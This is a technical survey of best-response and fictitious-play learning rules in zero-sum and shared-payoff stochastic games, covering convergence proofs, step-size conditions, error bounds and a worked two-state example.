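Player 2 always wants to match player 1's action. Player 1 has to weigh its immediate payoff against the state its action leads to. If both always pick action 2, player 1 averages 4.3 per round. It can raise this to 4.5 by picking action 1 in state 2, which lowers its immediate payoff by 2 but usually returns play to state 1, where its payoff is 7. Player 2 then changes its action in state 2 to match, which gives player 1 a reason to change again. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 picks each action with probability 0.5 in both states, and player 2 picks action 1 with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.45 in state 2.

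The process never gets there. It runs through eight pairs of policies in a fixed order, for ever. To show that the circuit does not shrink, Schoenmakers and colleagues first suppose that player 2 matches player 1's current policy without any delay. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between player 2's average and the equilibrium, in the probability for state 1, at a fixed point on the circuit. One circuit later it is

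$$\varepsilon' = \frac{225\,\varepsilon}{1+380\,\varepsilon}.$$

A small deviation therefore grows about 225-fold, and the deviations settle at $\varepsilon \approx 0.589$, far from equilibrium. In actual fictitious play, player 2 reacts late, which keeps its average outside that loop.

Fictitious play nearly always converges in one-state games with two players and two actions each, so the changing states prevent convergence in this example. The example is general-sum, and Schoenmakers and colleagues left the zero-sum case open. Whole-game best responses are still used as a numerical method. *Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs* (2026) analyses them for continuous-time games driven by random noise, where each player repeatedly solves a control problem against the others' fixed strategies.

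Perkins proposed an intermediate approach in 2013. A player best-responds state by state, but computes each continuation value exactly, assuming that both players will keep their current policies. This process converges only if the players are impatient enough.

### One continuation value for both players

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, got round the restriction on patience by having the players learn the continuation values separately from the policies. Their players do not work out what the current policies imply for the future. They carry a guess $u(s)$ for each state, the same guess for both players, and correct it slowly. Write $f_{s,u}(x_s)$ for player 1's expected payoff in the auxiliary game at state $s$, when the guess is $u$ and the players mix according to $x_s$. In continuous time the dynamics are

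$$\dot u(s) = \frac{f_{s,u}(x_s) - u(s)}{t}, \qquad \dot x^i_s \in \text{(best responses to } x^{-i}_s\text{)} - x^i_s .$$

Each policy moves towards the current best response at a constant rate, while the guess moves at rate $1/t$, so it is the running average of past auxiliary payoffs. Player 2's auxiliary payoffs are the negative of player 1's because both players use the same $u$.

The convergence proof relies on the guesses $u$ changing more slowly than the policies. Auxiliary payoffs are bounded, so $\dot u$ goes to zero and the auxiliary games barely change. As in Harris's argument, the duality gap then goes to zero, so the payoff $f_{s,u}(x_s)$ approaches the value of the auxiliary game. The equation for $u$ therefore becomes a slowed-down version of Shapley's iteration. The policies converge to the set of stationary optimal policies, and the guesses come within $K/t$ of the true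 values for some constant $K$.

This rate is measured in the flow's time $t$, which is the logarithm of the number of rounds. A gap of order $1/t$ would correspond to one of order $1/\ln n$ after $n$ rounds, and $\ln n$ is only about 14 after a million rounds. Leslie and colleagues do not extend the rate to play in discrete rounds.

In these dynamics both players adjust in every state at once. A second version is closer to actual play, because the game moves between states at random times that depend on the players' actions. Each player best-responds to its belief about the other in the current state and updates only that belief, while the common guess still changes in all states. In a third version, the discount factor drifts towards 1 more slowly than everything else changes, and the guesses converge to the limit that the discounted values approach as the players become fully patient.

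All three versions depend on the common guess $u$. Two players who start from the same $u$ and see the same actions can each keep a copy of it without communicating. But because $f_{s,u}(x_s)$ averages over both players' behaviour, each player must also record its own past actions and value a state by that record, even though it plans to play a best response.

### Two players with separate Q-functions

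Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar dropped the common guess. Player 1 keeps a belief $\hat\pi^2(s)$ about player 2's policy in each state and its own estimate $\hat Q^1(s,a)$ of the auxiliary payoffs, with one entry for every joint action. Player 2 does the same from its side. When play is in state $s$, player 1 takes any action that is best against its belief:

$$a^1 \in \arg\max_{a^1}\ \mathbb{E}_{a^2\sim\hat\pi^2(s)}\big[\hat Q^1(s,a^1,a^2)\big].$$

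It observes player 2's action $a^2$ and updates its belief about the current state only:

$$\hat\pi^2(s) \leftarrow \hat\pi^2(s) + \alpha_{c}\,\big(a^2 - \hat\pi^2(s)\big),$$

where $c$ is the number of visits to $s$ so far, including this one. It also updates its estimates for every joint action $a$ in that state:

$$\hat Q^1(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q^1(s,a) + \beta_{c}\Big(r^1(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat v^1(s') - \hat Q^1(s,a)\Big),$$

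$$\hat v^1(s') = \max_{a^1}\ \mathbb{E}_{a^2\sim\hat\pi^2(s')}\big[\hat Q^1(s',a^1,a^2)\big].$$

Both updates use the beliefs and estimates held before the round. The rule reduces to fictitious play when there is only one state, and to value iteration in small steps when there is only one player.

Both step sizes must go to zero and have infinite sums, and $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ must go to zero. Sayin and colleagues used $\alpha_c = (c+1)^{-0.51}$ and $\beta_c = 1/(c+1)$ in their simulation. The Q-function's step size is then about a tenth of the beliefs' after 100 visits to a state and about a hundredth after 10,000. Since $\alpha_c$ shrinks more slowly than $1/c$, the beliefs are weighted frequencies in which recent actions count for more.

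Player 1 has to know its own payoffs and the transition probabilities, and it has to see player 2's actions. It doesn't need to know player 2's payoffs or that the game is zero-sum, and the players don't share information with each other.

The two-state example from the first section illustrates the rule. In state 1, player 2 pays player 1 one unit if their actions match, a match on action 1 sends play to state 2 for one round, and the discount factor is 1/2. Both players start in state 1 with even beliefs and Q-functions equal to the immediate payoffs, and they break ties in favour of action 1. With the step sizes above, the first seven rounds are as follows, with beliefs and valuations shown as they stand at the start of each round.

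| Round | State | Player 1's belief that 2 picks action 1 | Player 2's belief that 1 picks action 1 | Actions | Player 1's valuation of state 1 | Player 2's valuation of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1, 1 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.851 | 0.851 | none | 0.870 | −0.274 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 1, 2 | 0.870 | −0.274 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.365 | 0.936 | 2, 2 | 0.863 | −0.193 |
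| 5 | 1 | 0.185 | 0.475 | 2, 1 | 1.094 | −0.546 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.266 | 2, 1 | 0.789 | −0.382 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.159 | 1, 1 | 0.873 | −0.296 |

Both beliefs should approach 0.562, and the two valuations 0.877 and −0.877. Seven rounds are far too few for that, but the players already disagree. From round 2 on, both are too optimistic. By round 3, player 1 expects to win 0.870 from there on, and player 2 expects to lose only 0.274. With the shared guess of Leslie and colleagues, the same beliefs and payoff estimates would give both players the same figure, 0.781.

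The disagreement carries over to the players' Q-functions. At the start of round 7, player 1 estimates that a match on action 2 is worth 1.343 to it, while player 2 estimates its loss from the same match at 1.158. The auxiliary game in state 1 is therefore no longer zero-sum, although the underlying game still is.

The convergence theorem also requires play to visit every state infinitely often with probability 1. Sayin and colleagues note that this holds if every joint action leads from every state to every other with positive probability. The example doesn't satisfy this sufficient condition, because play moves to state 2 only when both players choose action 1, but it still visits every state infinitely often. Best responses in state 1 cycle from (1,1) to (1,2), (2,2), (2,1) and back to (1,1). While play is at (2,1), player 1's choice of action 2 reinforces player 2's choice of action 1,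 so player 2 does not switch until player 1 does. Once the Q-functions change slowly enough to preserve this order, play cannot skip (1,1), so it keeps returning to state 2.

### Why the rule converges in zero-sum games

Because the Q-functions change much more slowly than the beliefs, the proof first treats them as fixed. Within one state, the beliefs then follow a best-response flow in a fixed game with payoff tables $\hat Q^1$ and $\hat Q^2$. Let $G = \hat v^1 + \hat v^2$ be the sum of the players' valuations of the state. Harris's calculation, with its leftover term for payoff tables that do not cancel, gives

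$$\dot G = -G + b^\top(\hat Q^1+\hat Q^2)\,c,$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the current best responses. The leftover term can push $G$ up, so $G$ alone no longer measures progress.

Sayin and colleagues replaced it with a new Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall along the flow. Let $m$ be the largest entry, in absolute value, of $\hat Q^1+\hat Q^2$, and pick a number $\lambda$ slightly above 1. Their function is

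$$V = \max\{\,G - \lambda m,\ 0\,\}.$$

The troublesome term is at most $m$, so $G$ falls whenever it is above $\lambda m$, and $V$ goes to zero. In the limit, the players' joint over-optimism about a state is therefore at most $\lambda$ times the mismatch between their payoff tables. It also cannot go far below zero, because a best response earns at least as much as a player's average behaviour, so $G \ge -m$.

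The next step turns to the slow updates. Add the two players' Q-updates for the same joint action. The immediate payoffs cancel, because the underlying game is zero-sum, and the mismatch $M(s,a) = \hat Q^1(s,a)+\hat Q^2(s,a)$ follows

$$M(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\beta_c)\,M(s,a) + \beta_c\,\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,G(s').$$

Up to an error that vanishes, $G(s')$ is at most $\lambda$ times the largest mismatch in the game, so each entry moves towards a target of at most $\gamma\lambda$ times that maximum. The proof requires $\lambda$ between 1 and $1/\gamma$, which is possible for every discount factor below 1. Then $\gamma\lambda<1$ and the mismatch goes to zero. In the two-state example, $\lambda = 1.5$ works, and the target is then at most three quarters of the current maximum.

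Once the mismatch is gone, $G$ also goes to zero, so each player's valuation of a state must approach the value of its own auxiliary game. The Q-update then becomes Shapley's iteration, taken in small steps with a vanishing error. Because that iteration is a contraction, the Q-functions converge to their equilibrium values.

If the stage payoffs are not exactly zero-sum, their sum stays in the update of $M$ as an extra term and the mismatch need not vanish. Sayin and colleagues show that when the two players' stage payoffs add up to at most $d$ in absolute value, each Q-function ends within $d(1+\gamma)/(\gamma(1-\gamma)^2)$ of the zero-sum solution for that player's own payoffs. This bound is $12d$ at a discount factor of 1/2 and about $211d$ at 0.9, so it is of little use for patient players unless the game is very nearly zero-sum.

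The theorem also needs a qualification. Sayin and colleagues state that beliefs converge to one stationary equilibrium, but Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some zero-sum games with a single state, the frequencies of fictitious play approach the set of equilibria without ever settling on one, however the players break ties. Suppose player 2 in the matching game also has a third action, with which it loses 1/4 whatever player 1 does. In equilibrium, player 2 always picks the third action, and player 1 may pick action 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. If player 1's initial frequencies lie outside that range, Moon's conditions hold and player 1's frequencies never stop changing.

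With one state, Q-functions that start at the stage payoffs change only by an added constant, and the belief step $\alpha_c=1/(c+1)$ satisfies the conditions when $\beta_c$ is suitably slower. The rule is then ordinary fictitious play, so Moon's result applies. The proof shows that the valuations converge and the beliefs approach the set of equilibria. In the two-state example the equilibrium is unique, so the beliefs converge to it.

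Sayin and colleagues also treat players who know neither their payoffs nor the transition probabilities. Such a player sees its realised payoff, the next state and the other's action, and corrects only the Q-entry for the joint action that the two have just taken. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random, so that it samples every entry. The step sizes must meet further conditions, which the pair above satisfies. The beliefs then end near an equilibrium, where no player can gain more than

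$$2\varepsilon D\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{\gamma(1-\gamma)^3}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \max_{s,a}|r^i(s,a)|.$$

In the two-state example, the bound is $288\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the value Sayin and colleagues use in their simulation, it is 5.76, although no player can ever gain more than 2 in this game. To bring it down to 0.1, the players would have to experiment only about once in 2,900 rounds. The method appears to do better in practice than the bound guarantees. In a random game with three states, four actions each and a discount factor of 0.8, the estimated values came close to the true ones, though more slowly and with more noise than when the players knew the game. Sayin and colleagues prove no rate of convergence for either version and leave that to future work.

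### Players who share one payoff

The last step above relies on Shapley's contraction, which is not available when all players share one payoff because the equilibria can then differ in value. Shared payoffs instead provide a quantity that tends to rise.

Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, use it for a discrete rule close to the dynamics of Leslie and colleagues. In each state the players count past actions in the usual way. They also keep one common estimate $u(s)$ per state, which they update in every state after every round $n$:

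$$u(s) \leftarrow u(s) + \kappa_n\big(f_{s,u}(x_s) - u(s)\big).$$

Here $x_s$ holds the observed frequencies of all players, including each player's own. The step $\kappa_n$ may be $1/(n+1)$ or shrink faster. In the first case, $u(s)$ is a plain average and moves as fast as the beliefs. The rule therefore works on a single timescale, which Baudin and Laraki see as a practical advantage.

In round $n$ each player moves its frequencies by a step of order $1/n$ towards its best response. Each move alone raises the common payoff $f_{s,u}(x_s)$ or leaves it unchanged. Simultaneous moves may interfere with each other, but the resulting losses are of order $1/n^2$ and have a finite sum. The total decrease in $u$ is therefore finite, and since $u$ is bounded, it converges. If the frequencies then stayed away from equilibrium, some player could keep improving by at least a fixed amount, and gains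 of order $1/n$ would add up without limit, which is impossible because $u$ is bounded. Hence the frequencies converge to the set of stationary Nash equilibria. These are equilibria of the full game, not just local ones, but the argument does not show that play reaches the best one.

Convergence on a single timescale is harder to prove in zero-sum games because no quantity rises steadily. If $u$ moves at a fixed fraction of the beliefs' speed, Baudin and Laraki prove convergence only to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to that fraction. They remove the error by repeatedly halving the fraction at times the players can compute in advance. So far, every theorem that establishes convergence to an exact equilibrium in zero-sum games relies on eventually slowing the continuation values.

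Under this rule, the players observe all actions, know the payoffs and transition probabilities, and hold the same estimate of $u$. In zero-sum games they must also follow the same halving schedule. Another theorem allows players to start from different estimates if their payoffs are identical or differ only by constants. The theorems state no rate of convergence, though Baudin and Laraki remark that their proof contains bounds for the zero-sum case but not for shared payoffs. Any general bound for shared payoffs would have to be slow, because fictitious play takes exponentially many rounds in some one-state games of this kind.

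They left open whether the rule with separate Q-functions also works when the players share a payoff. The difficulty is similar to the one in zero-sum games. Each player values states by its own best response, so the valuations diverge and the auxiliary games no longer have shared payoffs. *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022) solved this problem for any number of players when a single player controls the transitions.

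The single controller removes the difficulty for a simple reason. Suppose that player 1 controls the transitions and all Q-functions start equal. The stage payoff is common, so any later difference between player 2's and player 1's estimates comes from the continuation term:

$$\hat Q^2(s,a)-\hat Q^1(s,a) = \text{a quantity that depends on } s \text{ and } a^1 \text{ but not on } a^2.$$

This difference adds the same amount to the value of each of player 2's actions, so player 2 chooses exactly as it would with player 1's Q-function. All players therefore act as if they shared a payoff table. If the Q-functions start out different, the part of the difference that depends on the other players' actions shrinks to zero fast enough. With two controllers, the difference would also depend on player 2's own action and could change its choice.

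The same rule works in zero-sum games and in single-controller games with a shared payoff, without the players knowing which kind they are in. In the shared-payoff case, the proof also works with a single timescale. The Q-functions always converge, but the beliefs converge only if the auxiliary games at the limit have finitely or countably many equilibria. The result extends to players with different payoffs if a change in any player's action changes that player's stage payoff by the same amount as the controller's.

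This version updates all states in every round and assumes that the players know the transition probabilities, so it is closer to a computation than the rule for zero-sum games is. The players observe one another's choices in every state but don't need a common Q-function. The paper leaves open the speed of convergence and the case where players visit one state at a time and have to learn the transitions. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (2022) extends the approach to games in which the controller changes from state to state. Such a game may be zero-sum in some states and have shared payoffs in others.

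### Learning the transitions with smoothed responses

Baudin and Laraki's second rule does without knowledge of the game, and it covers both zero-sum and shared payoffs. The players estimate the transition probabilities and their own expected payoffs from past rounds, even if random noise disturbs the payoffs they see. They also smooth their best responses, as in the one-state rule. At the current state each player draws its action from the distribution that maximises

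$$\hat f_{s,u}(\pi, x^{-i}_s) + \varepsilon\, h(\pi, x^{-i}_s),$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated auxiliary payoff and $h$ is the bonus for mixing. Every action keeps a positive probability, so the players go on sampling the whole game without a separate rule for experiments.

As with one state, the frequencies converge to equilibria of the game with the bonus included. With shared payoffs, this holds even if the players update their estimate of $u$ as fast as their beliefs. In zero-sum games, an additional error remains, proportional to the speed of the $u$ updates relative to the belief updates. The players can reduce this error by slowing the $u$ updates in stages.

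The rule still requires some coordination. Each player observes the others' actions to form its beliefs and estimate the transitions. In zero-sum games, the players must start from the same initial values. Players must also agree on the bonus for mixing. With shared payoffs, everyone uses the same function $h$, and in a zero-sum game, one player's function is the negative of the other's. Player 1 then subtracts player 2's bonus when valuing every state. This keeps the game with bonuses zero-sum, but player 1 has to know how player 2 smooths.

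Baudin and Laraki derive convergence from a continuous-time flow, which gives no rate, and they point out that the rate is unknown for smoothed fictitious play in general. They prove convergence on average, for the frequencies of the players' actions, and list convergence of the policies in use as an open question. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does bound the number of rounds, but for a different smoothed best-response rule, in which players see only their own payoffs.

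Both of Baudin and Laraki's rules for actual play need a stronger condition on state visits than the rule with separate Q-functions. The game must be ergodic, meaning that for some fixed number of rounds $T$, play has a positive probability of getting from any state to any other in exactly $T$ rounds, whatever actions the players take. The two-state example is not ergodic, because two players who never both play action 1 stay in state 1 forever. As Sayin and colleagues describe it, Leslie and colleagues' version in which play moves through the states relies on a similar assumption, which the example does not satisfy either.

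The theorem for the smoothed rule, as stated, does not cover this game, but players using the rule still keep reaching state 2 because they choose action 1 with positive probability on every visit to state 1. Baudin and Laraki's unsmoothed rule has a variant that updates all states in every round, and the theorem for that variant covers the example because it needs no condition on visits. Adding a small chance of moving to either state after every pair of actions would also make the game ergodic, but it would slightly change the equilibrium.

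## Can best-response learning work from a player's own payoffs alone?

In fictitious play, a player watches its opponents' actions only to work out the expected payoff of each of its own actions. It can also estimate those payoffs directly, by trying its actions and recording the results. It then doesn't need to know what its opponents did, or even that it has any. But in each round it learns only about the action it just took, so its estimates for the other actions become outdated as its opponents keep learning.

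### Individual Q-learning in one-shot games

*Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (Leslie and Collins, 2005) studies players who keep one estimate $q(a)$ for each of their own actions and use these estimates to choose between them. It shows that such players generally cannot play a Nash equilibrium. When a player mixes at equilibrium, all the actions it uses have the same expected payoff, so accurate estimates are equal and don't determine how to mix. In state 1 of the two-state example, both actions are worth 0.877 at equilibrium, and the player cannot work out from these values that it should choose action 1 with probability 0.562.

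A smoothed best response gets round this by turning small differences between estimates into probabilities:

$$\sigma_\tau(q)(a) = \frac{e^{q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(a')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls the smoothing. At a high temperature the player mixes almost evenly, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Two players who each play a smoothed best response to the other are at a Nash distribution, which is an equilibrium of the game with an entropy bonus. In the auxiliary game of state 1, with the correct continuation values and a temperature of 0.1, player 1 chooses action 1 with probability 0.545 and player 2 with probability 0.572, compared with 0.562 for both at the Nash equilibrium. The gains the players could each make by deviating alone add up to 0.021.

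In individual Q-learning, a player draws an action $a$ from its smoothed best response $\pi$, receives $r$, and corrects the estimate for that action alone:

$$q(a) \leftarrow q(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\,\big(r - q(a)\big).$$

Dividing by $\pi(a)$ makes up for the player trying some actions less often than others. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the player takes an action a tenth of the time, each correction to that action's estimate has a step size of 0.1. The expected change per round is $\pi(a)$ times the correction, so $\pi(a)$ cancels, and every estimate moves at the same rate $\alpha$ towards what its action currently earns on average.

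This makes the rule an implicit form of smoothed fictitious play. Let $x$ be a running average of the opponent's policies, updated with the same steps $\alpha$. The payoff of action $a$ against $x$ then follows the same recursion as the expected value of $q(a)$. So apart from noise and an initial error that fades, the player's estimates are the payoffs it would compute if it believed the opponent played $x$, although it has no such belief.

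Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, had earlier reached the same flow differently, by updating the policy much more slowly than the payoff estimates. They proved convergence to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum games and in games where any number of players share one payoff, but found that the rule fails in Shapley's three-action game and in matching pennies with more than two players. Learning from payoffs alone thus shares both the convergence results and the failures of fictitious play.

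### Decentralised Q-learning in zero-sum stochastic games

With several states, a player can keep a local Q-function $q(s,a)$, with one entry for each state and each of the player's own actions. An entry can change because the opponent plays differently or because the continuation values have moved. The fictitious-play rules of the previous section separate these causes by updating the table of joint actions slowly, but a player must see the opponent's actions to keep that table.

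Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, have each player keep a separate estimate $v(s)$ of the value of every state and update that slowly instead. On its $c$-th visit to state $s$, the player draws $a$ from $\pi = \sigma_{\tau_c}(q(s,\cdot))$, receives $r$ and sees the next state $s'$. It then makes two updates, both from the estimates it held before the round:

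$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \min\Big\{1, \frac{\alpha_c}{\pi(a)}\Big\}\big(r + \gamma\, v(s') - q(s,a)\big),$$

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \beta_c\Big(\sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,q(s,a') - v(s)\Big).$$

The step $\beta_c$ shrinks faster than $\alpha_c$, as with $\alpha_c = c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta_c = 1/c$. Because $v$ barely changes, the joint payoff table behind the player's observations is nearly constant, and changes in $q$ mostly reflect changes in the opponent's policy. The player has to know a bound on its payoffs so that its initial estimates lie in the possible range. Both players use the same rule and the same kind of step sizes. Unlike in an earlier method by Arslan and Yüksel, neither has to hold its policy fixed during agreed phases.

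The convergence theorem has two versions:

- If the temperature levels off at some $\bar\tau > 0$, the value estimates end near the equilibrium values. It is enough that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The remaining error is at most
$$\bar\tau\,\max_s \ln\big(|A^1_s||A^2_s|\big)\,\frac{2+\lambda-\lambda\gamma}{(1-\lambda\gamma)(1-\gamma)},$$
where $|A^i_s|$ is the number of actions player $i$ has in state $s$ and $\lambda$ lies between 1 and $1/\gamma$.
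- If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the value estimates converge exactly. Play must then be able to reach every state from every other within a fixed number of rounds, whatever actions the players take.

Only the version with a positive final temperature covers the two-state example, where players can stay in state 1 forever. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, the error bound is about $14\bar\tau$.

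In both versions, a weighted average of each player's past policies also approaches an equilibrium, nearly or exactly. The theorem does not establish this for the policies the players are currently using. If the opponent instead settles on a fixed policy that gives every action positive probability, the player learns a best response to it, nearly or exactly. The proof adapts the Lyapunov argument for fictitious play, using payoff estimates in place of beliefs, and gives no convergence rate.

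The exact version has little practical value because the temperature has to fall extremely slowly. With estimates bounded by $D$, a smoothed best response at temperature $\tau$ can give an action a probability as low as roughly $e^{-2D/\tau}$, and dividing by this probability makes the correction enormous. The step $\alpha_c$ must be small enough to offset this, so the temperature can fall no faster than about $1/\ln c$. Sayin and colleagues simulated a random game with five states, three actions each and a discount factor of 0.6, starting the temperature at 0.07. Under their formula, the temperature falls only to 0.066 after a million visits to a state and takes about $10^{98}$ visits to halve. The value estimates approached the equilibrium values in their 20 runs, but this must be due to the low starting temperature rather than the decay. In a second game of the same size, they let the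 temperature fall quickly to 0.0002 and held it there, and the estimates again settled close to the equilibrium values. The error bound for that case is about 0.007, and values can be as large as 2.5.

### How many rounds it takes

Chen and colleagues gave the first bound on the number of rounds for a best-response rule of this kind. They start from the 2003 rule of Leslie and Collins, in which the player keeps its policy as a separate quantity:

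$$\pi \leftarrow \pi + \beta\,\big(\sigma_\tau(q) - \pi\big), \qquad q(a) \leftarrow q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - q(a)\big).$$

The player draws its action $a$ from $\pi$ and corrects only that action's estimate, without dividing the correction by $\pi(a)$. Leslie and Collins let $\beta/\alpha$ go to zero, whereas Chen and colleagues keep it at a small constant, so policies and estimates slow down together.

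For stochastic games they put this rule inside a second loop. During an inner loop of $K$ rounds, each player freezes its continuation values $v$ and runs the rule in every state, with $r + \gamma v(s')$ in place of $r$. At the end of the loop it sets

$$v(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)$$

and begins the next inner loop from the state where play has arrived. After $T$ such loops, the players have used $KT$ rounds of uninterrupted play. The theorem assumes that both players change loops in the same round, which takes a little more coordination than decentralised Q-learning.

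As in fictitious play with separate Q-functions, the auxiliary games are not exactly zero-sum. Chen and colleagues can nonetheless bound how fast this mismatch disappears, because each player values a state by its current policy instead of by its best response. If both players' $q$ estimates were exact, their new valuations of a state would satisfy

$$v^1(s) + v^2(s) = \gamma \times \text{(the average of the old } v^1(s') + v^2(s') \text{ over next states)},$$

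since the immediate payoffs cancel. The mismatch therefore shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ in every outer loop, apart from the errors in $q$. Valuations based on best responses would also contain the duality gap, which is why the fictitious-play proof needed a more elaborate argument and produced no rate.

With constant step sizes, the bound on the players' total possible gain from deviating has four terms:

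- The error from stopping value iteration after $T$ loops shrinks geometrically in $T$.
- The error from stopping each inner loop after $K$ rounds shrinks geometrically in $K$.
- The noise in payoffs and transitions contributes an error of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors.
- Smoothing contributes an error of order $\tau \ln m/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $m$ is the largest number of actions.

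More rounds and smaller steps reduce everything except the smoothing error, which depends on the temperature. The players need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or $1/\varepsilon$ when there is one state, "up to a smoothing bias", which means that $\varepsilon$ measures the distance to the error level set by the temperature.

*Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a simulation of a one-shot game with three actions per player. At the equilibrium, each player never uses one of its actions, but a smoothed best response gives every action a positive probability. Over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds each, the average gap levelled off, at higher values for higher temperatures.

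Lowering the temperature reduces the smoothing error, but the theorem then requires many more rounds. Take a one-shot game with two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, where the smoothing error is at most $2\tau \ln 2$. To bring this bound down to 0.1, the players need a temperature of about 0.072. The analysis then guarantees only that each action has a probability of at least $1/(1+e^{2/\tau})$, which is about $2^{-40}$, or one in a trillion. A player might therefore almost never test an action it has come to undervalue. To guard against this, the theorem uses a step size for the policy that is almost $10^{39}$ times smaller than the step size for the estimates. In general, the number of rounds the theorem requires for a true $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

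The later paper attributes the problem to a lack of exploration and changes one line of the algorithm. The policy now moves towards a mixture that puts weight $\tau$ on the uniform distribution and $1-\tau$ on the smoothed best response, so each action has a probability of at least $\tau/m$, which is 0.036 in the example above. With this change, the players reach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, in both one-shot and stochastic games.

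The exponent 8 comes from balancing the terms of the new bound. Smoothing and exploration cause an error proportional to $\tau$, so $\tau$ must be of order $\varepsilon$. The noise term is of order $\alpha^{1/2}/\tau^{3/2}$, so $\alpha$ must be of order $\varepsilon^5$. The policy's movement adds an error of order $\beta/(\alpha\tau^2)$, so $\beta$ must be of order $\varepsilon^8$, and the policy needs about $1/\beta$ rounds to settle. Halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at the headline rate. Chen and colleagues think the exponent is unlikely to be the best possible. They prove the same bound for a player who faces a fixed opponent, and they expect a direct proof for that case to give a much better bound.

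The $\varepsilon^{-8}$ bound applies to the final policies, not an average, but it holds in expectation and for step sizes chosen in advance for a target $\varepsilon$. It also needs a stronger condition on the states. The original 2023 result required only that some pair of policies make play visit all states without a fixed period, whereas the later theorem requires this of every pair of deterministic stationary policies. The two-state example meets the original condition but not the stronger one.

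### Three estimates at three speeds

The theorems of Sayin and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues cover only two-player zero-sum games. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) designed one learning rule that works both in those games and in games where any number of players share one payoff. The players don't have to know which kind of game they are in. Each player keeps a local Q-function, a policy and a value for each state. The policy is the "actor", which chooses actions, and the Q-function and the state values are the two "critics", which evaluate them.

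In round $k$ the player makes the following updates:

- **Fast critic.** For the state and action just used, $q(s,a)$ moves towards $r + \gamma v(s')$ with step $(k+1)^{-\rho_1}$ divided by the probability of the action.
- **Actor.** In every state, the policy moves with step $(k+1)^{-\rho_2}$ towards a response that takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\theta$ it picks an action at random.
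- **Slow critic.** In every state, $v(s)$ moves towards $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)$ with step $1/(k+1)$.

The exponents satisfy $1/2 < \rho_1 < \rho_2 < 1$, so the Q-function adapts to a nearly fixed opponent, and the policies adapt to one another in nearly fixed auxiliary games. The method uses no nested loops and no temperature. The actor is a weighted average of past best responses, much like the frequencies in fictitious play, but the players draw their actions from it, so the theorems concern the policies they actually play.

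In both classes of game, no player's possible gain from deviating ends above

$$\frac{2\theta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{i,s,a}|r^i(s,a)|.$$

The bound comes from treating the random choices as part of the game's rules, so that a random action replaces each player's chosen action with probability $\theta$. The players reach an exact equilibrium of this modified game. In the original game, a player could still gain by no longer experimenting, and the bound limits that gain. Experimenting changes the player's expected payoff in a round by at most $2\theta$ times the largest payoff, and it also changes the probabilities of the next state. Adding both effects over all future rounds gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With payoffs of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, an exploration rate of 0.002 gives a bound of 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same bound requires a rate of 0.000005.

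Donmez and colleagues only sketch the zero-sum proof, which follows the earlier arguments for fictitious play and decentralised Q-learning. Their main technical contribution is the proof for shared payoffs, which, like that of Baudin and Laraki, relies on a common payoff that tends to rise. The actor's target has the highest payoff, according to the current estimates, of all policies that experiment at rate $\theta$, so a step towards it never lowers the estimated payoff. This argument would fail for a smoothed best response, which may give up some payoff in exchange for more mixing.

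The players also hold separate continuation values, and the differences between them must vanish fast enough not to cancel the gains. The theorem therefore adds the conditions $\rho_2 \ge \tfrac32\rho_1$ and $\rho_1+\rho_2 > \tfrac32$. One step of the proof needs a correction. Donmez and colleagues put the difference between the players' payoff tables at order $1/k$, but their recursion only multiplies the difference by about $1-(1-\gamma)/(k+1)$ each round, which gives order $k^{-(1-\gamma)}$. The proof still works if $\rho_2$ is larger than $\gamma$. Players can choose such a $\rho_2$ for any discount factor, and the simulations satisfy the condition, with $\rho_2 = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.8$.

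Those simulations used random games with three states, three actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The zero-sum games had two players and the shared-payoff games had three. Each simulation ran for 10 million rounds, and Donmez and colleagues averaged the results over 10 trials. With $\theta = 0.002$ and $\rho_1 = 0.6$, the gap fell below the theoretical bound in both classes. The rule performed about as well as decentralised Q-learning in the zero-sum game and another independent method in the shared-payoff game. Decentralised Q-learning has no actor, so its gap is computed from the players' average play.

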